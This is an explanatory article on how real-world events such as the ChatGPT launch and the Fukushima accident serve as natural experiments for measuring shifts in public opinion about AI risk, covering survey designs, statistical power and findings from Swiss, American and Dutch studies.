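# Real-world events as natural experiments on public opinion about AI risk

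## How a news event can stand in for an experiment

Public opinion about AI risk is what people believe and feel about the harms artificial intelligence might cause, from lost jobs to human extinction, and what they want done about them. Hardly anyone has first-hand knowledge of the gravest harms. People learn about them from the news, which has come in bursts since late 2022. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 researchers and executives signed two public warnings, and that November OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, who returned within days. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shook the stock markets in January 2025, and in September 2026 researchers at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, warned of extinction. Each of these events gave millions of people much the same information within a few days, which raises the question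 of how far it changed their opinions about AI risk.

To study the effect of information, a researcher can run a survey experiment, randomly assigning respondents to read or see different things and comparing their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the material. But reading a paragraph on a screen does not closely reproduce the experience of following a week of headlines. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control exposes people to something, and the researcher compares exposed and unexposed people, or the periods before and after. The news is real, but the groups may differ in other ways because the researcher did not assign them at random. Erik Gahner Larsen, who has used the method, concedes in *Unexpected events and causal inference* that such a comparison is neither a perfect experiment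 nor, strictly, a natural one.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that draws public and political attention to a problem at the same time. Typical examples are oil spills, plane crashes and nuclear accidents, which cause visible harm. A product launch or an open letter fits the concept less well, because nobody has been hurt and journalists have to explain why it matters. The concept also concerns attention more than opinion, since an event can get many people talking about AI without changing their views of it.

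### What pollsters ask

Pollsters studying AI risk ask about at least four different things: how worried people are, how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction, whether companies should keep developing it, and whether governments should regulate it. The answers can change independently. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act. Someone who reads a warning may raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 1% to 5% without becoming more worried. Someone who tries a chatbot and finds it useful may worry less and still want a regulator. News that a foreign rival has caught up could make people more afraid of AI but less willing to slow it down.

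Support for regulation has little room to rise after a warning, because most people surveyed already favor it. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed surveys, mostly from North America and Europe, and found general support for careful management of AI, along with low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would manage it. Their review draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and the great majority of the questions concern beliefs and judgments. An event that frightened people without changing their beliefs might barely show up in such data.

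A researcher who tests several outcomes can also find an effect by luck. If an event has no effect and a researcher tests four unrelated questions at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" change is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance is somewhat lower for questions about AI because their answers are related, but a study that reports only the question whose answers changed deserves suspicion.

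### From two polls to a comparison group

The weakest evidence comes from two polls far apart in time. Pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time, a design called a repeated cross-section. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014) describes a German example. In August 2010, 62% of Germans wanted a complete exit from nuclear power. In March 2011, just after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, 71% did. The accident may not explain the whole nine-point rise, because in September 2010 the German government had extended the working lives of its reactors by seven to fourteen years, and that decision could have turned people against nuclear power on its own. The extension is a possible confounding event, meaning another event in the same period that could have caused the change. With only two polls,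 researchers cannot tell how much of the rise each event caused.

A series of frequent polls works better because it shows the pre-trend, the direction in which opinion was already moving. Suppose worry about AI rises by one point a month. Polls three months apart will then differ by three points even if the event between them changed nobody's mind. With monthly polls, a researcher can extend the earlier trend and measure only how far opinion departs from it. Researchers often can't do this for AI. Dreksler and colleagues name the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in the field.

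A panel questions the same people more than once, so a change in the results cannot come from the second poll reaching different people. However, the first interview may affect answers in the second. *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* (Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe, 2026) discusses two ways this can happen. Some respondents repeat their earlier answers to be consistent, which makes an effect look smaller than it is, and some form a view of an unfamiliar subject because a survey raised it. Both problems are worse when the interviews are close together, but when they are months apart, other news has had time to affect opinions.

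Everyone in a panel has lived through the event, so there is nobody to compare them with. Some panels therefore measure exposure, meaning whether each person heard about the event and how much. Researchers can then test whether opinion changed more among those who heard more. But people choose their news, and those who follow AI closely may already have been growing more worried, or more enthusiastic, before the event. People who have become worried may also remember more headlines.

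The unexpected-event design removes that choice. Occasionally, an event happens during a survey's fieldwork, the days on which interviewers or a website collect the answers. People who responded just before it and people who responded just after it answered the same questions from the same firm, and ideally only chance determined which group they were in. Scholars were using this method by 1969, when *Public Opinion Quarterly* published studies of the assassination of Martin Luther King and of an explosion in Johannesburg. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, gave the method its current name and set out the conditions under which it works.

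Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. The researcher takes the change among exposed people and subtracts the change among people with little or no exposure:

effect = (E_after − E_before) − (U_after − U_before)

Here E is the average answer in the exposed group and U the average in the other. Say the share worried about AI rises from 50% to 58% among people who follow the news every day, and from 40% to 43% among people who avoid it. The estimate is (58 − 50) − (43 − 40) = 5 points. The two groups may start at different levels, as they do here, but the estimate assumes that the share among news followers would also have risen by three points without the event. Nobody can observe that directly, although similar movements in the two groups in earlier survey waves make it more believable. If the news avoiders heard about the event from friends, the event also caused part of their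 three-point rise, and the five-point estimate is too low.

This ranking from weak to strong assumes studies of similar size and care. A panel of several thousand people can easily provide stronger evidence than an unexpected-event study with sixty respondents on one side of the event date.

### Fukushima and German opinion

Goebel and colleagues combined the last two designs with data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews about 20,000 people every year. Of 10,089 people who gave usable interviews in both 2010 and 2011, roughly half had their 2011 interview before the accident on 11 March and half on or after that day. The main outcome was the share who called themselves "very concerned" about environmental protection, which averaged about 30%.

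People who give their interview late in the season may be a different sort from those who give it early. But they were that sort in 2010 too, so the researchers could subtract the difference. Leaving out the terms for later policy decisions, their equation is

concern = β₀ + β₁ (late × year 2011) + β₂ late + controls + error

The variable "late" equals one for anyone whose 2011 interview fell on or after 11 March, and it has the same value in that person's 2010 record. The coefficient β₂ therefore captures any constant difference between these people and those interviewed earlier, and β₁ is the effect of the accident. The controls include age, education, employment and the month of the interview, and some versions of the model add a constant for each individual.

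Concern about the environment rose by about 20%, or some six percentage points from a base of 30%. Life satisfaction did not measurably change in Germany, nor did well-being in Switzerland or Britain. The case is instructive for AI because German reactors were no more dangerous on 12 March than on 10 March, and only what people knew or imagined had changed. In a poll on 14 March, 70% of Germans thought a similar catastrophe could happen in Germany.

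On that same 14 March, however, the German government announced the temporary shutdown of its oldest reactors. Anyone interviewed from then on had heard both about an accident and about a government that took it very seriously. Muñoz and colleagues call such reactions collateral events, and advise researchers to read the estimate as the joint effect of the event and the reactions to it. A warning from AI researchers likewise comes with ministers' replies and newspaper editorials, and a survey measures the combined effect of all three.

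The German concern did not last either. It began to fall about six weeks after the accident and fell further after 30 May, when the government announced a permanent exit from nuclear power. Goebel and colleagues attribute much of the decline to this policy. They argue that people had not simply forgotten the accident, because internet searches for renewable energy settled above their earlier level after an initial spike. This evidence is suggestive, but searches are an indirect measure of how much people still thought about the accident. Whatever caused the decline, a survey from late March would have been a poor guide to German opinion in July.

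### Conditions for a fair comparison

The unexpected-event design fails if different kinds of people answer at different times, and to some extent they nearly always do. Interviewers for the European Social Survey, a large academic study, tend to reach older people and people without jobs first because they are more often at home. In most countries, the respondents who took the most attempts to reach answered last. In online surveys, people choose when to respond. Bertoli and colleagues advise researchers to have the polling firm send invitations in batches and in random order. They show that demographic quotas, which firms often use to keep samples alike, can make the bias worse under some conditions. The event itself may also change who takes part, since people alarmed by a headline about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

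The usual check is a balance test, which compares the two groups on age, education, region and other traits that the event could not have altered. Muñoz and colleagues give the example of the European Social Survey's French fieldwork, which was under way when gunmen attacked the Paris offices of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015 and killed twelve people. Among 1,867 respondents, satisfaction with the government was 0.88 points higher after the attack on a scale from 0 to 10, almost half a standard deviation. But the later respondents were also younger, better educated and less likely to support the governing party. When the researchers kept only interviews within 20 days of the attack, most of these imbalances shrank, but the sample fell by five-sixths, to about 300 people. After they reweighted the groups to match, the estimate was 1.07 points.

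A narrow window also leaves less time for a confounding event, though it cannot exclude one on the same day. The 2016 attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day, so the national holiday could have contributed to a change in political attitudes. One test is to check whether an answer that the event should not affect also changed. Pew Research Center's *When the unexpected happens, what's a survey researcher to do?* (2019) describes a telephone survey that the American polling organization ran in South Korea. Two weeks into it, in June 2018, Donald Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un in Singapore. Confidence in Trump was 43% before the meeting and 48% after it. Confidence in Shinzo Abe, the Japanese prime minister, who had no part in the summit, was 10% both times. A survey about AI could make the same check with worry about crime or the climate. If those worries rise along with worry about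 AI, AI news is a poor explanation.

Some surveys fail this condition before any event occurs. In 2019, an election in Greece fell in the middle of Pew Research Center's fieldwork. The interviewers were working through the country region by region, so comparing answers from before and after the election partly meant comparing different regions. The researchers had to rely on regions with interviews both before and after the election.

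To check for a pre-trend, Muñoz and colleagues suggest splitting the people who answered before the event at the middle date and pretending that something happened then. If this placebo date also appears to have an effect, opinion was already moving or the sample was already changing. In *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, Frese (2026) ran more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries and found false positives at over twice the nominal rate of 5%, mainly because the mix of respondents changed during fieldwork and because opinions drifted. A result that barely reaches significance in this design is therefore much weaker evidence than the same result from a randomized study. Of 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 33 included balance tests, but only 17 tried several windows, 11 inspected the pre-trend and six tested a placebo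 date.

Another threat is that people may expect the event, so that some of its effect arrives early and raises the "before" answers. Bertoli and colleagues argue that few events are wholly expected or unexpected. For example, everyone knows when a televised debate will take place, but nobody knows who will win it. They ask researchers to say exactly what they are comparing the event with, since postponing an event at the last minute is different from never planning it. Timing can also be a problem when people choose the date. Unlike an earthquake, an open letter comes out when its writers decide, and they may pick a week when the public is already uneasy. This can distort the comparison even if the letter surprises the public.

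Finally, the question and the sampling method must stay the same. They normally do within a single survey, but comparisons between different firms' polls, which make up much of the evidence on AI, often break this condition.

Even when these assumptions hold, the design counts everyone who answered after the event as exposed, whether or not they noticed it. If 40% of people heard about a warning and their worry rose by 10 points, the survey will show an overall rise of four points. Statisticians call this figure the intent-to-treat effect. It measures how much the public moved, but understates how much the news persuades a person who hears it. Many people will also have heard similar warnings before, which reduces the effect of the new one.

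A single event is limited evidence, and intuition about the direction of its effect is not a safe substitute for studying more events. In *Terrorism and Political Attitudes*, Peri, Rees and Smith compared answers to the European Social Survey from shortly before and after fatal terrorist attacks. They found little evidence that the attacks turned Europeans against immigrants, although many would expect them to. Trust in parliament did tend to rise in the region under attack.

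### The smallest change a poll can find

Every poll carries sampling error, and a comparison of two polls carries the error of both. If shares p₁ and p₂ give a certain answer in samples of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

For two polls of 1,000 people with answers near 50%, this is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.0224, or about 2.2 percentage points. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, here 4.4 points, to count as significant at the 5% level. That is not yet the smallest effect the study can reliably find. If the true change were exactly 4.4 points, the estimate would fall short of the line half the time. To clear it in 80% of attempts, the true change has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it:

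minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

For the two polls, the minimum detectable effect is 6.3 points. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which usually makes the estimates noisier. If weighting multiplies the variance by d, known as the design effect, the minimum detectable effect grows by a factor of √d. With d = 1.5, a moderate value, it reaches 7.7 points.

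| Comparison, with answers near 50% | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| Two polls of 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| The same, with a design effect of 1.5 | 7.7 points |
| One survey of 1,000, event at the midpoint (500 and 500) | 8.9 points |
| One survey of 1,000, event near the end (800 and 200) | 11.1 points |
| Difference-in-differences, four groups of 1,000 | 8.9 points |
| Panel of 1,000, where 20% change their answer | 4.0 points |
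| Two polls of 10,000 | 2.0 points |

The designs that deal best with bias are often the least able to detect small changes. Difference-in-differences estimates four averages instead of the two in a simple comparison, which adds sampling error. An event during fieldwork splits a single sample into two smaller groups, at best evenly. Panels are the exception, because most people give the same answer twice and only those who switch add noise. Small changes are also easier to detect when the share of people giving an answer is close to 0% or 100%. Near 10%, for example, two polls of 1,000 people can detect a change of 3.8 points.

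A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. The five-point rise in South Korean confidence in Trump was not statistically significant, and Pew Research Center suspected that the small number of interviews after the summit was the reason. A regression that held age, sex and education constant did suggest a real increase. Small studies can also exaggerate effects. If an event raises support for a view by two points, two polls of 1,000 people would have to show a rise of at least 4.4 points, more than double the true change, for the result to be statistically significant. Newspapers that report only significant changes from polls of this size will therefore overstate small effects.

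### The wording of the question

Larger polls reduce sampling error, but they don't remove the effect of differences in wording, which can be larger than any effect in the table. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a survey company's newsletter, compares two American polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 42% thought so while 41% thought the reverse. Pew asked whether people felt concerned or excited, and found 50% concerned and 10% excited. If a dramatic event had happened between the two polls, a reader could have mistaken this gap for a collapse in public confidence. The firms and their samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but it can be explained without any change in Americans' opinions.

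Second Raven then put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults on 30 October 2025, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. The optimists' lead was thirty points, compared with one point in the Ipsos poll. The newsletter treats this as a familiar result, but the difference seems to need more explanation. In its survey 30% took neither side, against 17% in the Ipsos poll, which suggests that the two polls offered different answer options or reached different kinds of people.

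The company also had an AI interviewer ask respondents what they had been thinking of. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, such as help with finding information or saving time, 62% agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had given some thought to effects on society, such as those on jobs or privacy, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. People who already dislike AI may be more likely to think of society, so thinking of it may not have caused their answers. If it did, news could shift poll results by changing what respondents think of, and no check on sampling would detect the change. For example, after a month of headlines about extinction, a respondent who used to picture a program that writes emails may picture a superintelligence instead, and so judge a different thing when answering the same question.

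## Public opinion before and after the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could type a question and get a fluent answer. According to the magazine Humanist Perspectives, ChatGPT had 100 million users after just over two months. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, a week later.

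Several research groups happened to have surveyed the public about AI in 2021 or early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and could put the same questions to a new sample in 2023. Most of them found that people had become warier. The headline *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, from the American nonprofit Sentience Institute, sums up the usual interpretation. The headline is right about the timing, but it is harder to establish that ChatGPT caused the change, because much else happened between the surveys.

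### Swiss views on decisions made by AI

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults between 20 January and 12 February 2022 and another 1,488 between 26 July and 22 August 2023. The same polling firm recruited both samples with quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted them to match the population on those traits as well as education and political orientation.

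Respondents first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions, with examples such as Siri, self-driving cars and facial recognition. The researchers asked them to disregard systems that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films. The study therefore measures acceptance of fairly ordinary software and gave respondents no way to express fears about superintelligence.

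The questions concerned seven decisions:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- making a medical diagnosis
- choosing job applicants to interview
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Respondents rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision. They also chose who should make it: AI alone, AI with a human checking, a human with advice from AI, or a human alone.

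Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, while the share who found it "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. The shares giving the three milder answers hardly changed. The share who wanted a human alone to decide rose from 18.0% to 25.5%, largely offset by a fall in the share who wanted AI with a human checking. Two-thirds of respondents in 2023 still preferred some combination of human and machine. Average acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven decisions according to the paper's main figure, and for five according to its text.

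It is not obvious why the launch of ChatGPT should have changed these answers, since ChatGPT does not set insurance premiums or decide whether to release prisoners. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news stories about biased or false output from chatbots damaged the reputation of AI in general. They found that the share of articles mentioning AI had tripled in a database of 187 Swiss news outlets. They also concede that respondents may have pictured a more autonomous system in 2023 than in 2022, despite reading the same definition.

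The study also reports that gaps between social groups widened. Acceptance among university graduates stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Acceptance fell significantly among women for five decisions, but among men only for loans. The gender gap grew for medical diagnosis and for ending therapy. French speakers, who were already more skeptical than German speakers, became less willing to accept AI in medicine.

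The evidence for these wider gaps is weaker than the evidence for the overall fall. In a regression that held other traits constant, graduates scored 0.042 points higher on acceptance than people with other advanced education in 2022, and 0.148 points higher in 2023. Only the 2023 gap is statistically significant, but that does not show that the gap grew. The increase of 0.106 points has a standard error of √(0.067² + 0.058²) = 0.089, so chance could easily have produced it. The same calculation for gender gives an increase of 0.074 points with a standard error of 0.108. The gender gap may have widened for medical decisions alone, but the researchers examined many combinations of traits and decisions, which makes it more likely that some gaps would appear to widen by chance.

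Baumann and colleagues ran only two survey waves, 17 months apart, so they cannot tell whether acceptance was already falling before the AI boom. They claim only an association between the boom and the fall in acceptance. They also had no unexposed comparison group. By the second wave, only 3.6% of respondents had never heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it, although nearly half of that sample had a university degree.

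### Perceived harm, rights and regulation in the United States

The questions in Sentience Institute's own survey, AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), are closer to AI risk. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 1,232 American adults from November and December 2021 and of 1,169 others from April and May 2023. The largest increase was in the share who agreed that AI may harm them personally, which rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. The share who agreed that it may harm people in the United States rose from 64.5% to 70.4%, and for future generations the share rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. All three increases are statistically significant.

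Opinions about policy changed less. Support for banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can suffer or feel pleasure, rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions tested. Support for giving such systems legal rights was 37% before and 38% after. The institute also publicized its finding that 63% of Americans would ban AI smarter than humans, but it first asked that question in 2023, so there is no 2021 figure for comparison.

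AIMS has its own confounding event. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. Google dismissed him, and the story received worldwide coverage. Responses to a survey about sentient machines were especially likely to reflect that debate.

Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, surveyed nearly 500 Americans in March 2021 and a similar number in April 2023 about a computer system able to do any intellectual task that a human can do. Respondents in 2023 believed more strongly that someone could build such a system and objected more strongly to giving it the same rights as a human. Support for building it was weak and did not change significantly. None of the three questions measures perceived risk directly, although the one about whether to build the system comes close.

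The two samples also came from different sources, because Google closed its survey service in late 2022 and the researchers moved to Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Some of the change may therefore reflect a difference in who responded. AIMS found no change on a similar but differently worded question about rights, which adds to that suspicion. With only 500 people in each sample, the surveys could also have missed a shift of several points in support for building such a system.

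Among politicians, the clearest change was in support for regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans, so a change in the party mix cannot explain the overall increase.

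The same officials' expectations of specific effects, such as more surveillance or fewer jobs, did not change significantly, and neither did their support for specific policies. One interpretation is that they came to want rules without becoming more afraid of any particular harm, but the survey could also have missed modest changes in policy support. To keep the questionnaire short, Hatz and colleagues gave each official only five of the fifteen policy questions, which left about 170 answers per question in each year, too few to reliably detect a change much smaller than 15 points. The share of officials who expected the overall impact of AI up to the year 2100 to be negative did rise, from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. That question was also the outcome measure for an experiment within the survey, which makes the comparison less reliable.

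Politics may have driven the officials' answers as much as technology did. State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and local politicians may have followed their parties. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out these influences.

| Survey | Before | After | What it measures | Other events between the waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
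| Baumann and colleagues | Jan–Feb 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Acceptance of AI decisions | LaMDA debate, GPT-4, both warnings of 2023 |
| Anthis and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2021 | Apr–May 2023 | Perceived harm, support for bans and rights | LaMDA debate, GPT-4, pause letter |
| Jones and Skiena | Mar 2021 | Apr 2023 | Belief in human-level AI, support for building it and for its rights | LaMDA debate, GPT-4, pause letter |
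| Hatz and colleagues | Spring 2022 | Spring 2023 | Expected effects, support for regulation | GPT-4, pause letter, state bills on AI |

The "pause letter" of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to developing the most advanced AI. The other warning, a short statement about the risk of extinction, followed at the end of May. Each of these comparisons spans the launch of GPT-4 and at least one of the warnings, so none can isolate the effect of ChatGPT.

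### Two weeks after the launch

Pew Research Center happened to run a survey between the launch of ChatGPT and the events that followed. It asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question measures the balance of people's feelings about AI in general, so someone who dislikes automated phone menus and someone who expects human extinction can give the same answer.

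In November 2021, 37% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share was 38% when Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 people between 12 and 18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It had risen to 52% in the next survey, of 11,201 people between 31 July and 6 August 2023, reported in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*.

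With samples this large, neither sampling error nor a steady earlier trend can explain a rise of fourteen points. Concern had risen by one point in the thirteen months before December 2022, and at that pace it would have risen by less than another point by August, so about 13 points of the rise depart from the earlier trend. One weakness is that the wording changed from "artificial intelligence computer programs" in the 2021 question to AI in the later one, which could have hidden a small movement between the first two readings.

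The December figure is evidence against the simplest version of the claim about ChatGPT, which is that the launch itself alarmed Americans. If it had, some of the alarm should have shown up within two weeks, unless very few people had noticed the launch. That is possible, since only 26% said they had heard a lot about AI, and many of them probably had something else in mind. The figure also makes the LaMDA debate a less likely cause of the changes in AIMS, because six months after that debate Americans were about as concerned as they had been in 2021.

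Nearly all of the rise therefore took place between mid-December 2022 and the end of July 2023. During those months ChatGPT reached most of its early users, GPT-4 and Bard came out, and both warnings appeared. The AIMS interviews were over, or almost over, when the extinction statement appeared, and perceived harm had already risen by then. If the two surveys measured the same change in opinion, some of it came before that statement. Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, later built an automated system that collects new answers every day, but no comparable source is available to date the early 2023 change more closely.

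### Was ChatGPT the cause?

How much of the 13-point change can be attributed to ChatGPT depends on what would have happened without it. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, Google might have kept Bard back for longer, and an open letter about advanced AI would probably have attracted less attention. Because ChatGPT started that chain of events, it plausibly accounts for much of the change. The published surveys offer only indirect evidence for the separate claim that people became worried because they tried the chatbot or read about it.

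In Pew's surveys, concern rose between December and August from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. For people who had heard nothing, the published totals imply that concern was about 46% in December and a little under 40% in August, though rounding makes both numbers uncertain by several points. Concern thus seems to have risen only among people who had heard some news about AI, as we would expect if the news caused the rise.

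But concern rose slightly less among people who had heard a lot than among those who had heard a little. The groups also did not contain the same people each time. Someone who had heard nothing in December and a lot by August changed groups, and may have been worried all along. The share who had heard a lot grew from 26% to 33%, but this group was the least concerned of the three in December, so its growth alone would have slightly lowered overall concern.

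Another American poll casts doubt on the idea that people became warier because they had learned more. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023), the share of adults who thought AI's positives outweighed its negatives fell from 48% in 2021 to 38% in 2023. Morning Consult (2023), which conducted the poll, found no matching growth in knowledge. In both years, 47% said they had heard of AI and knew a little about it. But people may rate their knowledge against what they think there is to know, and ChatGPT may have raised that standard along with their knowledge. Researchers with panels in Denmark and the Netherlands could check more directly whether the people who encountered the news were the ones who changed their minds.

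### After 2023

Concern about AI has not returned to its earlier level. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (August 2026) put it at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. American concern about AI has thus stayed almost level for three years, whereas German worry about the environment began to fade six weeks after Fukushima. The high level does not depend on Pew's wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent American surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

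Concern about AI has stayed higher since early 2023, but AI has remained in the news, and later events may have renewed a worry that would otherwise have faded. Concern has also changed considerably within age groups, even though the overall level has been steady. The table gives the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
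|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 37 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 38 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 52 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 51 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 52 |

Between December 2022 and August 2023, opinion shifted by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Such an even rise is better explained by news that reached everybody than by first-hand use of chatbots, which was presumably more common among the young.

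After 2023, the age groups diverged. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen in every survey since then, reversing 12 of the 16 points it had gained. The 2026 survey had only 3,488 respondents, fewer than the earlier ones, so its figures by age are less precise, but three consecutive falls are unlikely to be due to sampling error. Concern among people aged 30 to 49 and those over 65 has stayed close to its 2023 levels. Among adults under 30, it dipped in 2024 and then rose by 16 points in two years, more than it had risen around the launch of ChatGPT.

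Worry about work is a more plausible explanation for that second rise than an event from 2022. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next twenty years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that young adults had also become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients' health. Among all adults, 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable.

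## Following the same people after ChatGPT: news exposure and use

The Swiss and American researchers whose surveys spanned the launch of ChatGPT questioned new people each time. Anthis and colleagues barred anyone from taking part twice. This kept a first interview from influencing a second, but it meant they could not tell which Americans had become warier. In such surveys, the average answer can change because people change their minds (attitude change) or because different people answer (composition change).

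Suppose that 70% of technology enthusiasts and 30% of everyone else approve of AI. If enthusiasts make up half of one sample and a quarter of the next, approval falls from 50% to 40% although nobody has changed their mind. In general,

change in the average = Σ s̄ Δa + Σ ā Δs

where s is a group's share of the sample and a its average answer. Δ marks the change between the two surveys, and a bar marks the mean of the two. The first sum is attitude change and the second is composition change.

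Pollsters use quotas and weights to match a population's shares of women or older people, but they rarely know its share of technology enthusiasts. Yet attitudes to AI can affect who answers. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combines humans with AI. Those who thought it likely averaged 3.63 on a scale of attitudes to AI, against 3.13 for those who thought it unlikely. A survey that does not advertise AI should have less of this problem, but most surveys lose some participants before the end. About a third of the people who started Baumann and colleagues' first Swiss questionnaire, and 30% of those who started the second, gave up or failed an attention check.

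In a panel, researchers can restrict the analysis to people who answered both times, which keeps every group's share constant and makes the second sum zero. They can also relate each person's change in opinion to what that person read or used in between. But some people drop out, so the results describe only those who stayed.

### News coverage and Dutch opinion

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested a theory of how people come to fear a technology. Sociologists call a burst of concern a "moral panic" when a society largely agrees that something threatens it and exaggerates the danger. In most versions of the theory, journalists first make a new technology seem important and then harmful, and their audiences follow. If that happened with ChatGPT, Dutch news and opinion should both have become more negative during 2023, and opinion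 should have worsened most among people who read the most negative coverage.

The researchers recruited 2,216 adults from the online panel of the polling firm I&O Research and asked how many days a week they used each newspaper and news site on a list. In four later waves, all in 2023, they asked whether people had heard of ChatGPT. Those who had heard of it rated how large its effect on society would be and whether it would make society worse or better. After removing careless respondents, the researchers had 1,212 people in the first of these waves and 750 in the last.

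| Wave in 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Effect on society, from none (1) to large (7) | Society worse (1) or better (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

To estimate what each person had read, Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 17 print and online outlets. For each wave, they counted the articles from the four weeks before fieldwork and calculated

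exposure = ln Σ (days per week the person uses an outlet × number of ChatGPT articles in that outlet)

The researchers then measured the tone of each article. Software translated every sentence that mentioned ChatGPT into English, and a language model classified it as positive, neutral or negative. An article's score was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. To estimate how much favorable or unfavorable coverage a person had seen, the researchers multiplied each outlet's term in the sum by the average score of its articles.

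People learned about ChatGPT from the news. For those who had not yet heard of it, the researchers used a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict who would have heard by the next survey wave. The coefficient for news exposure was 0.10 (standard error 0.03), holding age, education, social media use and several other traits constant. The predicted share who learned about ChatGPT between waves was 45% among people with news exposure one standard deviation below average and 54% among those one standard deviation above. Some of the overall rise in awareness may come from the survey itself, since anyone asked about ChatGPT in February had heard of it by April.

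For opinions, the researchers used a model that predicts each answer from the same person's previous one:

answer = β₀ + β₁ (previous answer) + β₂ wave + β₃ news + controls + personal constant + error

All variables are measured in standard deviations. Exposure to negative news had a coefficient of −0.01 (standard error 0.04) on people's expectation that ChatGPT would make society better, and exposure to positive news had a coefficient of 0.04 (standard error 0.03). Strongly positive or negative news had no measurable influence on how large an effect people expected ChatGPT to have. The share of negative sentences in the coverage fell during the year. The panic theory's predictions about negative news and its influence on opinion therefore failed.

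The averages in the table suggest that people's expectations of ChatGPT's influence rose in the spring and then stayed level. Dubèl and colleagues instead conclude that people came to expect less influence from ChatGPT and became slightly more positive about it. They base this on the coefficient for survey wave, which tracks change over time and was about −0.10 for the size of ChatGPT's effect and 0.09 for whether society would be better. The first coefficient is negative because the model compares each answer with the one before, and only the spring wave brought an increase. Similarly, opinions of ChatGPT worsened in the spring and had recovered by the summer, which appears in the model as an improvement.

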